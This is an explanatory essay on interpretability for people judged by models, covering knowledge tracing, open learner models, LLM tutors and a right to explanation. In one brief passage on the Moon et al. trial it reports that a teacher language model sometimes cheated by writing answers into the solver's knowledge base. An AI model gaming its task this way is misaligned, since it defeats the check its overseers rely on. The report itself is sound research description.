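# Interpretability when people can see a model's outcome but not its reasoning

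## What a person sees when a model judges them

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a machine learning model turns its inputs into its output. The question of who needs it has become more pressing now that models score exams, screen university applications, set loan terms and advise judges on bail, because the people affected often get a result without an explanation. In education, researchers have been building intelligent tutoring systems since the early 1970s. This software adapts its help to a running model of the student, and some researchers have spent decades working out how to let students see that model.

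A student practising fractions with such a system gets one problem right and the next one wrong, and the software sets another fractions problem without giving a reason. She may read it as a penalty for the mistake, as part of the standard number of exercises, or as a sign that her right answer did not count, and nothing on the screen shows her which reading is correct.

Her case has three parts that are easy to confuse. The *outcome* is what she sees, which here is the next problem but for someone else might be a grade, a hint or a refused loan. The *assessment* is the model's estimate about her, such as a 37% chance that she has mastered adding fractions. The *reasoning* is how the software got from her answers to the 37%, and from the 37% to another problem.

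The assessment is part of the learner model, a tutoring system's record and estimate of what a student knows, does or feels. Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis (2018), in *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning*, treat it as the defining feature of an intelligent tutoring system. Simpler educational software compares a student's response with stored solutions and chooses the next step from the result. A full tutoring system also has a domain model, which covers the subject, and a pedagogical model, which covers how to teach it. The pedagogical model assigns the extra fractions problem based on the figure in the learner model.

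### How the 37% comes about

Many tutoring systems produce such figures by Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that goes back to Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*. Knowledge tracing means estimating, answer by answer, the probability that a student has mastered a skill. The Bayesian version assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it, that each attempt gives her some chance of acquiring it, and that she never loses it again. It needs four numbers for each skill:

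- L, the probability that she has the skill, which starts at some initial value;
- S, the slip rate, the chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly anyway;
- G, the guess rate, the chance that a student who lacks the skill answers correctly;
- T, the learning rate, the chance that a student who lacks the skill picks it up on any one attempt.

Each answer changes L in two steps. The software first weighs the answer as evidence by Bayes' theorem, and then allows for what the student may have learned from the attempt:

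- after a right answer, L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- after a wrong answer, L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]
- then, in both cases, new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose the student starts with an estimated 0.40 chance of having the skill, with a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1. Her first answer is right. The chance that she has the skill and answers correctly is 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that she lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. Given her right answer, the chance that she has the skill is therefore 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, raising the estimate to 0.775.

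Her second answer is wrong. The chance that she has the skill and slips is 0.775 × 0.1 = 0.0775, and the chance that she lacks it and doesn't guess correctly is 0.225 × 0.8 = 0.18. The estimate falls to 0.30, and the learning step raises it to about 0.37.

After one right answer and one wrong answer, she is slightly below where she began because the wrong answer counts for more. Students who have the skill get a problem right 90% of the time and students who lack it 20% of the time, so a right answer is 4.5 to 1 evidence for mastery. A wrong answer is 8 to 1 evidence against it, because students who lack the skill get a problem wrong 80% of the time and students who have it only 10% of the time. Together the two answers cut the odds of mastery nearly in half. On that evidence alone, her estimated probability of mastery would be 0.27, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.37.

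The order of the answers also matters, though a student is unlikely to guess this. If she had made her mistake first and then answered correctly, the same formulas would have put her at 0.53. After an early mistake the estimate is very low, so the learning step more than doubles the odds of mastery, and the correct answer then multiplies those higher odds. Two students with identical marks can therefore fall on opposite sides of 0.40.

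### From the next problem to the bar to the rule

Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, describe programming and mathematics tutors that used this method, some of them in about 150 American schools. The software kept setting problems in a section until its estimate for every skill in that section reached 0.95. With that threshold, the student at 0.37 gets another fractions problem. She would also have got one after two right answers, which would have raised her estimate from 0.40 to only 0.945. If she sees only the next problem, she cannot tell whether her estimate is close to the threshold or lower than when she started.

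A bar showing 37% removes that confusion. The programming tutor had such a display, the Skill Meter, with a bar for each skill, shaded to show the probability that the student had it, and a check mark once she reached mastery. (A learner model that the student can view, question or change is an *open learner model*.) The student can see which skill the software is tracking and that, by its estimate, she probably lacks it. If she thinks she understands fractions well, she now has a specific claim to dispute. She still doesn't know why the figure is 37% rather than 60%, or how much more practice she needs to finish the section.

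She can answer both questions from the formulas and the threshold. Her mistake counted for more than her success, and three right answers in a row would take her to 0.75, 0.94 and 0.99, and so out of the section. She can also find grounds to object. Corbett and colleagues set the four numbers in advance by fitting them to earlier students' answers, then adjusted them somewhat for each student according to her total errors, so the slip rate mostly reflects how other students performed. If she belongs to a group that often mistypes, 0.1 may be too low for her, and with a slip rate of 0.3 the same two answers would have left her at 0.55. The rule also makes no allowance for forgetting, so a student who has gone rusty over the summer could object to that.

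Few schoolchildren will read three formulas, and they do not have to. An *explanation* is an account, given to a particular person, of why a model produced an output. Here a teacher could say, "People who can do these rarely get them wrong, so a mistake counts for a lot. Three right in a row will finish the section." The teacher can know this explanation is true because the model is interpretable. If a model is opaque, a separate method has to produce the explanation afterward, and that explanation may not match what the model did.

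Specialists do not reliably distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability". Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, added notes after publication to correct their own chapter, which had applied a well-known definition of "interpretability" to "explainability" and reversed another researcher's classification of the terms. The difference between understanding a result and knowing how it was produced does seem to be real for users. Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, had 43 people try prototype software for building predictive models and rate the experience. In a statistical analysis of the ratings, being able to make sense of a result and being able to explain how the system had produced it were distinct factors, with a correlation of only 0.33.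 The sample was small and consisted of data scientists and subject experts, so the study is weak evidence about schoolchildren, but it fits the case of a student who understands what 37% means and cannot say where it came from.

### The same job done by a neural network

Deep knowledge tracing, which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the formulas with a recurrent neural network. This kind of network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a block of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) describes the steps. Each answer enters as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position encodes which task the student attempted and whether she succeeded. The network combines this row with the old hidden state to make a new one, and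 a final layer converts the new state into a probability of success on every possible next task. Training adjusts the network's connections until these probabilities fit the recorded answers of many students.

That procedure doesn't require any number in the network's hidden state to stand for mastery of fractions, and Khalid and colleagues note that there is no immediate way to extract an estimate of ability from the hidden state. The network's size adds to the difficulty. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, counted roughly 250,000 adjustable parameters in the original network when it covers 50 skills, against 200 for the Bayesian method, and described reading meaning into individual weights as "pretty much impossible". Anyone with access to the network can still write out every multiplication that led to a prediction, but no person could follow the complete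 record.

The network also draws on more of the student's history than Bayesian knowledge tracing, which keeps a separate model for each skill and so uses only her answers on fractions to estimate her skill at fractions. The network takes in everything she has done, in order, and Khajah and colleagues suggested that it could pick up the overlap between skills, the effect of mixing different exercises and her general ability. A run of errors in geometry last week may have lowered her predicted success on fractions. Designers accept the network's opacity because such networks often predict answers better, though how much better is in dispute.

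A tutor built on the network could show the student her chance of getting the next problem right, but not her chance of having mastered the skill. These differ because she might know the skill but slip, or lack it but guess correctly. Under the Bayesian rule, for example, a 37% chance of mastery gives her a 46% chance of a correct answer.

That leaves a tutor with less information for deciding whether she has practised enough. Khalid and colleagues tested each type of model on 1,000 simulated students, letting it choose the tasks and decide when to stop. Bayesian tracing mostly stopped after six to eight tasks, close to the ideal. The network stopped too early in 24% of cases, and in most runs it continued until the researchers cut it off at 30 tasks. They had trained it on only 500 simulated students, and deep models do best with far more data, so the result is weak evidence about large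 commercial systems. But it does show that a student could get another fractions problem for no reason that anyone could state in terms of fractions.

Researchers have tried to make such networks easier to interpret. *RegKT* (Girard, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of interpretability to the network's flexibility, and constrains it with a term drawn from item response theory, a family of statistical models used to score tests. *DIKT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that most deep models still represent students with numbers that are hard to connect to individual skills, and proposes a network that produces a level between 0 and 1 for each skill. The network turns these levels into a chance of success on each skill that a problem requires and multiplies the chances together. If a problem needs two skills and the student's chances are 0.9 and 0.5, the prediction is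 0.45, and she can see which skill lowers it most. But the skill levels still come from layers of neural network, so she would not see how her answers led to them.

Tutors built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, often have no assessment to show. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies of such tutors and found an explicit estimate of the learner's state in only 20. In 14 of those, the estimate influenced what the tutor did next. A chatbot may respond well to the student's mistake without producing any figure for her grasp of fractions. Asking the chatbot for its reasons is no substitute, according to Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, who warn against treating a language model's account of itself as a faithful description of how it reached its answer.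 They also tested a widely used language model as a replacement for knowledge tracing, and its estimates of mastery sometimes changed smoothly but in the wrong direction. With the numbers in the fractions example, by contrast, the Bayesian rule could never lower a student's estimate after a right answer, and she could check that herself.

### Who is asking

So far the person asking has been the student. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that whether a system is interpretable depends on who it is supposed to be interpretable to, and they sort the people around a system by role. Three groups matter most here. The *affected person* is the one the outcome is about, whether or not she operates the system. A *professional user*, such as a teacher, doctor or loan officer, uses the output to do a job. *Developers* build and maintain the system.

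One person can hold several of these positions. Someone planning a drive with a phone app operates the system, makes the decision and lives with the result. A loan applicant doesn't operate the system. An employee of the lender enters the data and reads the score, and more senior staff have already decided what the lender does with it. The fractions student is in between, because she uses the software herself but her teacher may be watching the same estimates on a dashboard.

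According to *GFGE* (2026), a developer may want to inspect the data or the model's structure, an expert in the field may ask whether a prediction fits what the field knows, and an affected user may ask what caused the outcome and how to change it. In the fractions case, the developer wants to know whether a guess rate of 0.2 still fits this year's students. The teacher wants to know whether a low bar means that the girl needs help or just a few more exercises. The girl wants to know why she got another problem and what will make the problems stop.

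An explanation that serves one group can be useless to the others. *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, a 2025 paper on the design of explanations, recommends technical precision and detail for developers, something operators can act on quickly, and language plain enough for affected people to seek a remedy. The groups' interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may not want applicants to understand a scoring system well enough to game it. A student who knows that three right answers will release her may similarly be tempted to copy them from a friend.

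Current transparency practices seem to serve developers best. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026. They found that 53% of developers said current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, as did 49% of policymakers and 28% of ordinary users. Smith and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and asked about tools that people choose to use. They did not aim to reach people like the loan applicant, who never use the system that scores them.

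### The argument and three views on it

Models now make or shape decisions that can affect a person's schooling and later life. The argument for making them interpretable is that someone who sees the outcome but not the reasoning cannot learn from the judgement, tell whether it deserves her trust, or contest it if it is wrong. On this view, people should be able to follow how the model works. Conati and colleagues argued that education needs interpretable models because explanations are often part of what a tutor is there to teach, and because students and teachers need them to trust its advice. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), who study predictions of success in online courses in *Evaluating the Explainers*, also see a compelling need for interpretability in education, and point to settings where students can see a decision's effect but not its grounds. Kieser and colleagues tie the need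 to autonomy, which in their view requires that people can understand decisions about themselves. Conati and colleagues conceded that their field had yet to study systematically who benefits from interpretability, when, and how much.

Most of the disagreement is over the last step, since a person might get what she needs without an interpretable model. Researchers on open learner models hold that students should be able to inspect the model of them, so the girl should see the 37%, and perhaps the evidence behind it, and be able to dispute it. On a second view, institutions owe the people they judge reasons that those people can challenge, but the reasons may or may not have to come from the model's own workings. On a third view, a model may stay opaque if people have tested it well enough. The girl's assurance would then come from evidence that students who get these extra problems do learn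 fractions.

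## The view that students should be able to inspect the model of them

One argument for showing students the model is that teaching has lasting effects. A tutoring system decides what a student practises, when she gets help and when she moves on. Conati and colleagues argued in 2018 that such choices can affect her learning and development for life, and they therefore treated education as a high-stakes use of AI. One unneeded fractions problem wastes two minutes, but a year of work pitched too low because of a figure that nobody checked could keep a child out of the higher maths class.

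High stakes are a reason to get the model right, but a school could do that by testing the software on many students. They do not alone show that the student should check the figure herself. Conati and colleagues argue that education is different because the reason for a judgement is often part of the lesson. A student may need to understand why the system marks her answer wrong, or why it counts a topic as learned. If she writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a tutor can explain the mistake using only arithmetic. Explaining why she stands at 37% requires the learner model, and that explanation belongs in the lesson only if she ought to be learning how to judge her own knowledge. Researchers on open learner models think she should. A student who can see that she is weak on unlike denominators can decide to work on them, and a student who is surprised by the figure has a reason to look again at what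 she thought she knew.

Conati and colleagues also wanted tutoring software to give reasons for its advice, because students who distrust the advice will not follow it and teachers who distrust the software will not use it in class. These are claims about behaviour, so only experiments can settle them. One problem is that a persuasive explanation can make people trust a bad model as easily as a good one.

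Machine learning makes all of this harder to provide. The first tutoring systems grew out of expert systems, programs that apply handwritten rules, and their designers could trace any conclusion back to a rule. By 2018 the field was moving away from that method for two reasons. Online courses were producing so much data that statistical models became attractive, and researchers wanted to support activities that nobody knew how to describe in rules. For example, software that helps a student explore a physics simulation needs some standard of good exploration. Few teachers could write one down, but a machine learning model can find one in records of earlier students. Researchers had also trained models to estimate students' emotional reactions and their confidence in their own abilities. Students can use what they know about themselves to dispute these estimates, but the methods that produce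 them are among the hardest to explain to students. Conati and colleagues concluded that every AI technique in a tutor needs to be interpretable.

### From Self to Kay

The idea of opening the model is much older than that argument. According to *Enhancing learning by Open Learner Model (OLM) driven data design* (Kay, Bartimote and colleagues, 2022), John Self, an early researcher on AI in education, proposed it in 1990. His chapter was titled *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling*, which suggests he had a practical motive, since software cannot reliably work out what a student knows from her answers alone. By 1999 he had described 15 forms of openness in tutoring systems.

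Other researchers soon let students interact with the model as well as inspect it. In 1994 Cook and Kay let students add their own ratings of how well they had mastered a concept. In 1995 Bull, Brna and Pain let students challenge the system's rating and then complete tasks to show that they had the skill. Upton and Kay's system Narcissus, from 2009, let students set the standard they wanted to reach.

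Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, gave a reason for letting students inspect the learner model that does not depend on whether it improves their marks. In *Whither or wither the AI of AIED?* (Kay, 2015), she wrote that she had always treated the model as the learner's personal data, that a person and a machine are not equals, and that the person should keep a sense of control. She also called learner modelling "deeply fallible", because data about learners are noisy and incomplete, and wanted students to be able to correct the result.

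Evidence against open learner models would affect Kay's reasons and those of Conati and colleagues differently. If experiments showed that students learn no more when they can see the model, the teaching argument would be much weaker, but a student would still have a claim to see her own data. That claim is narrower, since it supports showing her the 37% and the answers behind it but does not by itself bar a school from using a model whose arithmetic nobody can follow.

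Kay also noted that her own learner models, and those of other prominent researchers in the area, were typically simple. She chose the simplest method that did the job, partly because a simple model is easier to show to a student, and some reviewers complained that her papers contained no AI. Conati and colleagues also acknowledged that the vast majority of open learner models over thirty years had used hand-built knowledge rather than machine learning. Researchers therefore had decades of experience with models they had designed for students to read but little with models not designed to be readable, which limits how far this tradition can guide people who work with neural networks.

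### Viewing, negotiating and editing

Designers have opened the model to very different degrees. Britland's (2010) master's thesis, *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model*, which Susan Bull supervised, follows Bull and Kay in listing five kinds of open model.

| Kind | What the student can do | Who settles what the model holds |
|---|---|---|
| Viewable | See the assessment | The system |
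| Co-operative | Supply some of the information herself | Student and system share the work |
| Persuadable | Claim a different level and answer questions to prove it | The system, on the strength of her answers |
| Negotiable | Dispute the assessment and discuss it with the system | Both |
| Editable | Change the assessment directly | The student |

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Conati and colleagues call a model "scrutable" when students can merely view it. Kay and colleagues use the word for a model that a student can question to find out why her rating is what it is, which activities determined it, whether to trust it and how to raise it. They illustrate this with a university course in Java programming. Each topic has a green cell, darker for greater mastery, and clicking the cell for one kind of loop opens a list of the activities behind its colour. A student who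 had a lot of help with the quizzes might realise from the list that the cell overstates what she can do alone.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education* (Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues, 2022), which Conati and Kay co-wrote, uses "scrutable" in Kay's sense. They prefer it to "transparent" because it implies that finding the answers takes effort. It also sets a lower expectation, since a student may make that effort and still understand only some aspects of how a sophisticated system works.

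One of the viewable models that Conati and colleagues describe did use machine learning. TARDIS coached unemployed young people for job interviews by having them talk to animated recruiters. Sensors recorded their gaze, gestures, posture and voice, and a model judged qualities such as whether the voice had enough energy. Afterwards each user saw pie charts of these judgements and a timeline that showed the raw signals beside the system's interpretation. Human advisers used the same display to discuss the interview. A small controlled study found that users who had the display improved in key behaviours. TARDIS shows that a designer can make a machine-learned model partly inspectable by displaying its inputs next to its conclusions.

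Mr Collins, a language tutor that Bull and Pain described in 1995, went further than inspection by letting the student negotiate the model. It stored two sets of ratings, the system's estimate of the student's knowledge and her confidence in that knowledge. The student and the system could each challenge a rating, offer evidence, ask for an explanation or accept a compromise. If they could not agree, the system kept both ratings and showed them to her.

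### When the student disagrees

Mabbott and Bull (2006), in *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, gave students a learner model in seven formats and let them edit it directly, try to persuade the system to change it, or negotiate. Conati and colleagues describe how the negotiating system handled disagreements. Suppose the fractions student used it. She sees 37%, registers that she disagrees, and proposes a higher figure. The system shows her the evidence for its assessment, such as earlier answers that may point to a misconception. She might see that she added the denominators and withdraw the objection. If she still disagrees, the system asks her a series of targeted questions, and she can get the figure changed by answering them well. To do this, the software has to keep a detailed record of what she did as well as a running estimate of her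 skill.

In a tutor that uses Bayesian knowledge tracing, the questions at the end of this procedure could count as further answers. Three right answers would raise her from 37% to 99%, just as three more exercises would. The negotiation lets her see the evidence and choose when to be tested, but it gives her no say over how the system weighs the evidence. If she often mistypes, so that the tutor's slip rate is wrong for her, she can't use this procedure to challenge it. A few designers have tried to give students more say. In xOLM, a mathematics system that Van Labeke and colleagues described in 2007, a student could object to how the system had used a piece of evidence, for instance because she had misunderstood what an exercise asked for. If the dispute stayed unresolved, her objection stood.

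Mabbott and Bull found that many students were less comfortable with direct control over the model than with arrangements where the system had the final say. Conati and colleagues report that students liked editing least of the options, because they did not trust their own judgement and expected targeted support from the software. From this and a later comparison, they drew the broad conclusion that users prefer and trust negotiation.

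The evidence that editable models reduce trust is limited. Conati and colleagues write that studies have shown this, but later in the same paper they call the finding that students liked editing least "anecdotal evidence". That finding comes from a 2006 study of what students felt comfortable with, which may have little to do with what helps them learn or what makes the model accurate. Discomfort can also come from a misunderstanding that a designer could clear up. Britland notes that in earlier research some students mistook the learner model for an assessment and thought that changing it would be cheating. Conati and colleagues also cite a 2017 system by Basu and colleagues, which they class as editable, in which students made good progress with detailed, step-by-step support. They take this to mean that students need help along with control.

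A better reason for caution about editing is that students may edit badly. Britland tested this in 2010 with 20 university students who had studied C programming. They answered multiple-choice questions on six topics, and the system used their latest five answers on a topic to place them on a five-point scale, from believing a statement to not believing it. Without telling the students, the system also added two errors to each student's model, a misconception that her answers did not support and knowledge that she had not shown. Most of the students corrected the misconception, but none corrected the undeserved credit.

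The other edits in Britland's study followed the same pattern. Of the 17 students who changed anything, 15 ended with a model that showed a stronger student than their answers did. One very weak student moved the scales by 16 of a possible 24 points, always upwards. Nothing was at stake, which may have encouraged careless editing, and the students could read teaching material during the study, so some of the upward changes may have reflected what they had just learned. Even so, the pattern makes sense, because people notice being underrated more readily than being overrated. A tutor that accepted these edits would have set several students work that was too hard for them.

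How much this matters depends on what the model is for. If it only helps a student plan her revision, she is the one harmed when she overrates herself. If it also decides her next exercise, or if her teacher reads it, an inflated figure can mislead other people. Kay was willing to let students enter false information about themselves, because her systems stored it so that it didn't corrupt the rest of the model and allowed more than one interpretation of the same record. Mr Collins similarly kept both ratings. A school that adopted this approach could show the girl's own figure beside the 37%, but would then have to decide which one to use when choosing the next problem.

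### What a skill bar leaves out

Every open learner model involves choices like these. In 2016 Bull and Kay organised them into four questions for designers, which Conati and colleagues summarise. The first is why to open the model. A designer may want to make it more accurate, honour a right of access, win trust or encourage reflection. The second is which parts to open, and the third is how students reach the model and what they can do to it. The fourth is who may see it, since teachers and parents may want access as well as students.

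The answers depend on one another. A bar for each skill may be enough to prompt a student to reflect on her weak points. If the aim is accuracy, she needs to see the answers behind the bar to tell whether the system has made a mistake. If her parents can see the bar, she has a motive to inflate it. The question about parts allows the most variety. The designer may show the current estimate or past ones, include or leave out the system's uncertainty, keep close to the model's real workings or simplify them, and explain or not explain how the model affects what the student gets next. Two tutors with open learner models could share almost none of these features.

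That variety helps to resolve an apparent contradiction. Swamy and colleagues, arguing for interpretable models, mention open learner models in passing as an example of the problem, a setting where students can see a decision's effect but not the grounds for it. Conati and colleagues present open learner models as a remedy, the way to let students see into the system.

Both can be right, because a skill bar shows the assessment but not the reasoning before or after it. The fractions student's bar at 37% doesn't show how the data led to that assessment or how the assessment leads to an outcome.

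Zhu and Seif El-Nasr (2021), in *Open Player Modeling*, explicitly make this distinction for computer games, many of which model the player much as a tutor models the student. At their lowest level of openness, players see only the model's result. At the next level they see the process that led to it, and at the highest they can also edit the model. At the lowest level, for example, a game might tell a player that it has rated her highly skilled and is therefore sending harder enemies, but not what she did to earn the rating. They also point out that editing demands the most understanding. A game for physical rehabilitation might model how far a patient can move a joint, and an error in that figure could cause an injury. A patient who could see and change the figure might prevent the injury, provided they understood how the game used it.

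Some of a student's questions require a more explainable learner model than others. In *Learner Modeling Interpretability and Explainability in Intelligent Adaptive Systems*, Zapata-Rivera and Arslan rate how explainable the model must be for a tutor to answer each question. Questions about a student's strengths or progress towards mastery require low to medium explainability. Questions about what information went into her rating, or whether she can add evidence to change it, require medium or high explainability. Zapata-Rivera and Arslan judge Bayesian knowledge tracing to be of medium interpretability and place both deep knowledge tracing and large language models in the lowest class. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but they are consistent with Conati and colleagues' point about design that the more a student can do to the model, the more interpretable its underlying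 representation may need to be.

The view that students should be able to inspect the model affects the choice of model. A designer can draw a bar for almost any system that produces a number for each skill, including a neural network. But for a student to challenge that number, the system has to connect it to her answers in a way she can follow. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to say how much students should be able to see. If a bar were enough, a school could meet the demand without answering the girl's question about the extra problem.

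### Tutors with no model to open

All these designs assume that the tutor has a learner model. Adak and colleagues found that most tutors built on large language models have no explicit one. When a student asks a chatbot how well she is doing, its reply may not describe anything that influenced its hints.

In December 2025, Hooshyar and colleagues argued that language models alone cannot serve as responsible tutors in schools. Their main objection is that the models learn from general text rather than from records of students answering successive questions, so they keep no stable, explicit account of what a particular student knows. Without one, a tutor can respond to a student's current mistake but has little basis for deciding what the student should do next month.

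In support, they cite a 2025 experiment by Borchers and Shou, who took 75 scenarios from a real tutoring system. Each contained a problem, the student's correct and incorrect steps, hints and other context. Borchers and Shou removed one element at a time, gave the resulting versions to three language models and checked whether the 1,350 responses changed. The responses changed reliably only when the student's incorrect steps were removed, so the models made little measurable use of anything else about the student.

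Hooshyar and colleagues then ran their own test on records from ASSISTments, a mathematics platform that American schools use. They compared how well a deep knowledge tracing network and Llama 3 8B, a small open language model from 2024, predicted whether a student would get the next question right. Their main measure was the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.83 and the language model 0.69. After nearly 200 hours of further training on student records, the language model reached 0.77.

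They also counted how often each model's estimate of mastery moved the wrong way, falling after a right answer or rising after a wrong one. The language model's estimate moved the wrong way in 50% of cases, which is no better than chance, and in 45% after further training. In one sequence, a student correctly answered three questions on multiplying and dividing integers, and the trained model raised its estimate, dropped it to 50% and then raised it back to 85%. A student watching these changes on a mastery bar would reasonably conclude that the bar was broken.

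The network that did best in the comparison also moved its estimates the wrong way in 41% of cases, so its bar would have puzzled students nearly as often. Hooshyar and colleagues treat its reasoning as at least partly traceable, whereas Zapata-Rivera and Arslan class it as a black box alongside language models. The test also suited the language model badly. The prompt required a single-digit reply and contained question numbers, skill names and a record of right and wrong answers, but not the student's working, which a language model might read well. Llama 3 8B was far from the strongest model available even in 2025, and the models of late 2026 may well track students more accurately.

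Greater accuracy would not meet the demand for inspection, though. If a chatbot always chose the ideal next exercise but kept no explicit estimate of the student, she would have no figure to look at, evidence to check or entry to correct. That might satisfy someone who cares only about good teaching, but not someone who follows Kay, because the software would still be acting on judgements about the student that she could not see.

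Hooshyar and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of software, so that a knowledge tracing model keeps the record of what the student knows and the language model draws on that record when it writes hints and explanations. The student could then have a skill bar again. The bar would help explain her hints only to the extent that the language model uses the record. If the language model mostly reacts to her latest mistake, as the models in the experiment by Borchers and Shou did, the 37% on the screen could be accurate and still have no effect on the chatbot's hints.

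In *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling*, Moon, Rosé and Stamper (2026) aim to build software whose knowledge people can read and edit, and whose behaviour follows from that knowledge. They use a strong language model as a teacher and a much smaller one as a problem-solver. The solver attempts a problem using a written knowledge base. If it fails, the teacher examines the record of the attempt, works out what was missing and adds it to the knowledge base in plain language, with a note of when it applies. One entry is that cellulose is a dietary fibre that humans cannot digest. The solver then tries again, until it succeeds.

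In their trial the solver got through 27 biology problems this way, averaging about three rounds each, and the knowledge base grew to 188 entries. The solver failed the 28th problem 150 times, and the researchers stopped. As entries accumulated, it had more trouble finding the relevant one. In some cases the teacher had also cheated by writing the answer into the knowledge base.

The trial produced a model of an artificial problem-solver, which Moon and colleagues say they have not validated against real students. They hope that deleting entries could one day let them simulate a student who lacks particular knowledge. For now, the more useful part of their work may be a check they suggest for their own system. The small model may solve a problem using knowledge from its original training instead of the written entries. To find out, they propose deleting the entry that a problem depends on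 and seeing whether the solver still gets the answer. If it does, it didn't need the entry. Designers could apply the same check to a tutor with an open learner model by changing the figure on the student's screen from 37% to 90% and seeing whether she gets different exercises or hints. If she gets the same ones, the figure doesn't affect how the tutor chooses them.

### What a chatbot has inferred

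Language models form impressions of the people who use them, even when no designer has asked for a learner model. A chatbot may write more simply for someone whose spelling suggests a child. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues tried to show users these impressions. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal numbers of LLaMA-2-Chat 13B, an open model, as it processed a conversation. A dashboard beside the chat showed the readings and updated them as the user typed. Users could also set an attribute, and the software then shifted the model's internal numbers to match, which changed its answers.

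The dashboard is close to an editable learner model for a system that never had one. A network's hidden numbers carry no labels, so the dashboard relies on a second model trained to supply them. Users could also alter a reading and watch the answers change, which is a version of the check that Moon and colleagues suggest. In a study with 19 participants, people valued seeing the readings and felt more in control. The group was small and newer models have long since surpassed the one they used, so the study is weak evidence of how a wider public would react.

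Like the skill bar, the dashboard shows a user what the model has inferred about her but not why. She can see that the chatbot has inferred she has no degree, but not which of her words led to that inference. She also has to trust the probe, which can be wrong about what the network has inferred, and the inference itself can be wrong. The information is also more sensitive than a student's skill with fractions. A student expects a tutor to keep track of her mistakes, but she may not expect it to estimate her family's income. Showing her that estimate could offend her, but it would also give her the first chance to correct it.

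In 2024, OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT that let users read and delete saved items. The list works like a basic model of the user that people can inspect without training, but it covers only what the software has written down. When OpenAI extended the feature in 2025 so that ChatGPT could also draw on past conversations, that material did not appear in the list. A student using ChatGPT as a tutor could delete the note that she struggles with fractions and still get easier problems, because ChatGPT could draw on the conversations in which she struggled.

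## The view that people are owed reasons they can challenge

On the second view, an institution that judges people owes them reasons they can use to challenge its judgments, even if they learn nothing from the reasons and never use the software. The people judged may include a loan applicant or a teacher whose employer rates her by formula. Neither has a screen like the one that shows a student her tutoring software's open learner model, or the one where a ChatGPT user can read at least part of what the software has stored about her.

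### Why reasons might be a right

In 2009, Washington, D.C. began using a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers for dismissal. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) compares people in this position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested without being told the charge. He cannot contest the accusation, and he could not have avoided it, because he does not know the rules.

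Josef K. lacks what the philosopher Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests to those who make the rules, plan around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. The fractions student would have it if she had a say in whether 0.95 is a sensible threshold for finishing a section, knew that three right answers would get her over it, and could show that a slip rate fitted to other pupils is wrong for her.

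Vredenburgh sets three conditions for an interest to ground a right: the interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat, the right must protect it better than the alternatives would, and the right's burdens must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest in being given reasons is weighty enough only in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. It is not weighty enough for film recommendations, which people can ignore. Children cannot leave compulsory schooling if they object to the software's rule, so schools seem to qualify, at least when the software decides something more important than which exercise comes next.

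The second condition is the hardest to meet, because evidence of unfair treatment might serve the same purpose as an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test in the applications. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that one score. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns only that she scored "red", or that her credit record counted against her, is unlikely to know what the employer thought the score measured or how well the score measures it. To object, she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it.

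The third condition raises a dilemma about cost. A simple explanation of a complicated model may leave out what mattered, a detailed one may be useless without an expert's help, and writing a personal explanation for everyone would be very expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people a high-level account of the rules and free experts who can help them use it, as a caseworker helps someone with a welfare claim. The institution could keep using its complex model to make decisions and explain those decisions with a simpler set of rules, checked against the model's outputs.

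On this argument, people may be owed reasons without being owed an interpretable model. That makes the right easier to honour, but a person may then be challenging a simplified account of the decision rather than the process that produced it. Vredenburgh accepts that a misleading simplification can create an illusion of understanding, and therefore lets the requirement vary with the stakes. When a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the right rules out any procedure so opaque that they cannot learn how to meet its rules. When an institution is handing out benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough.

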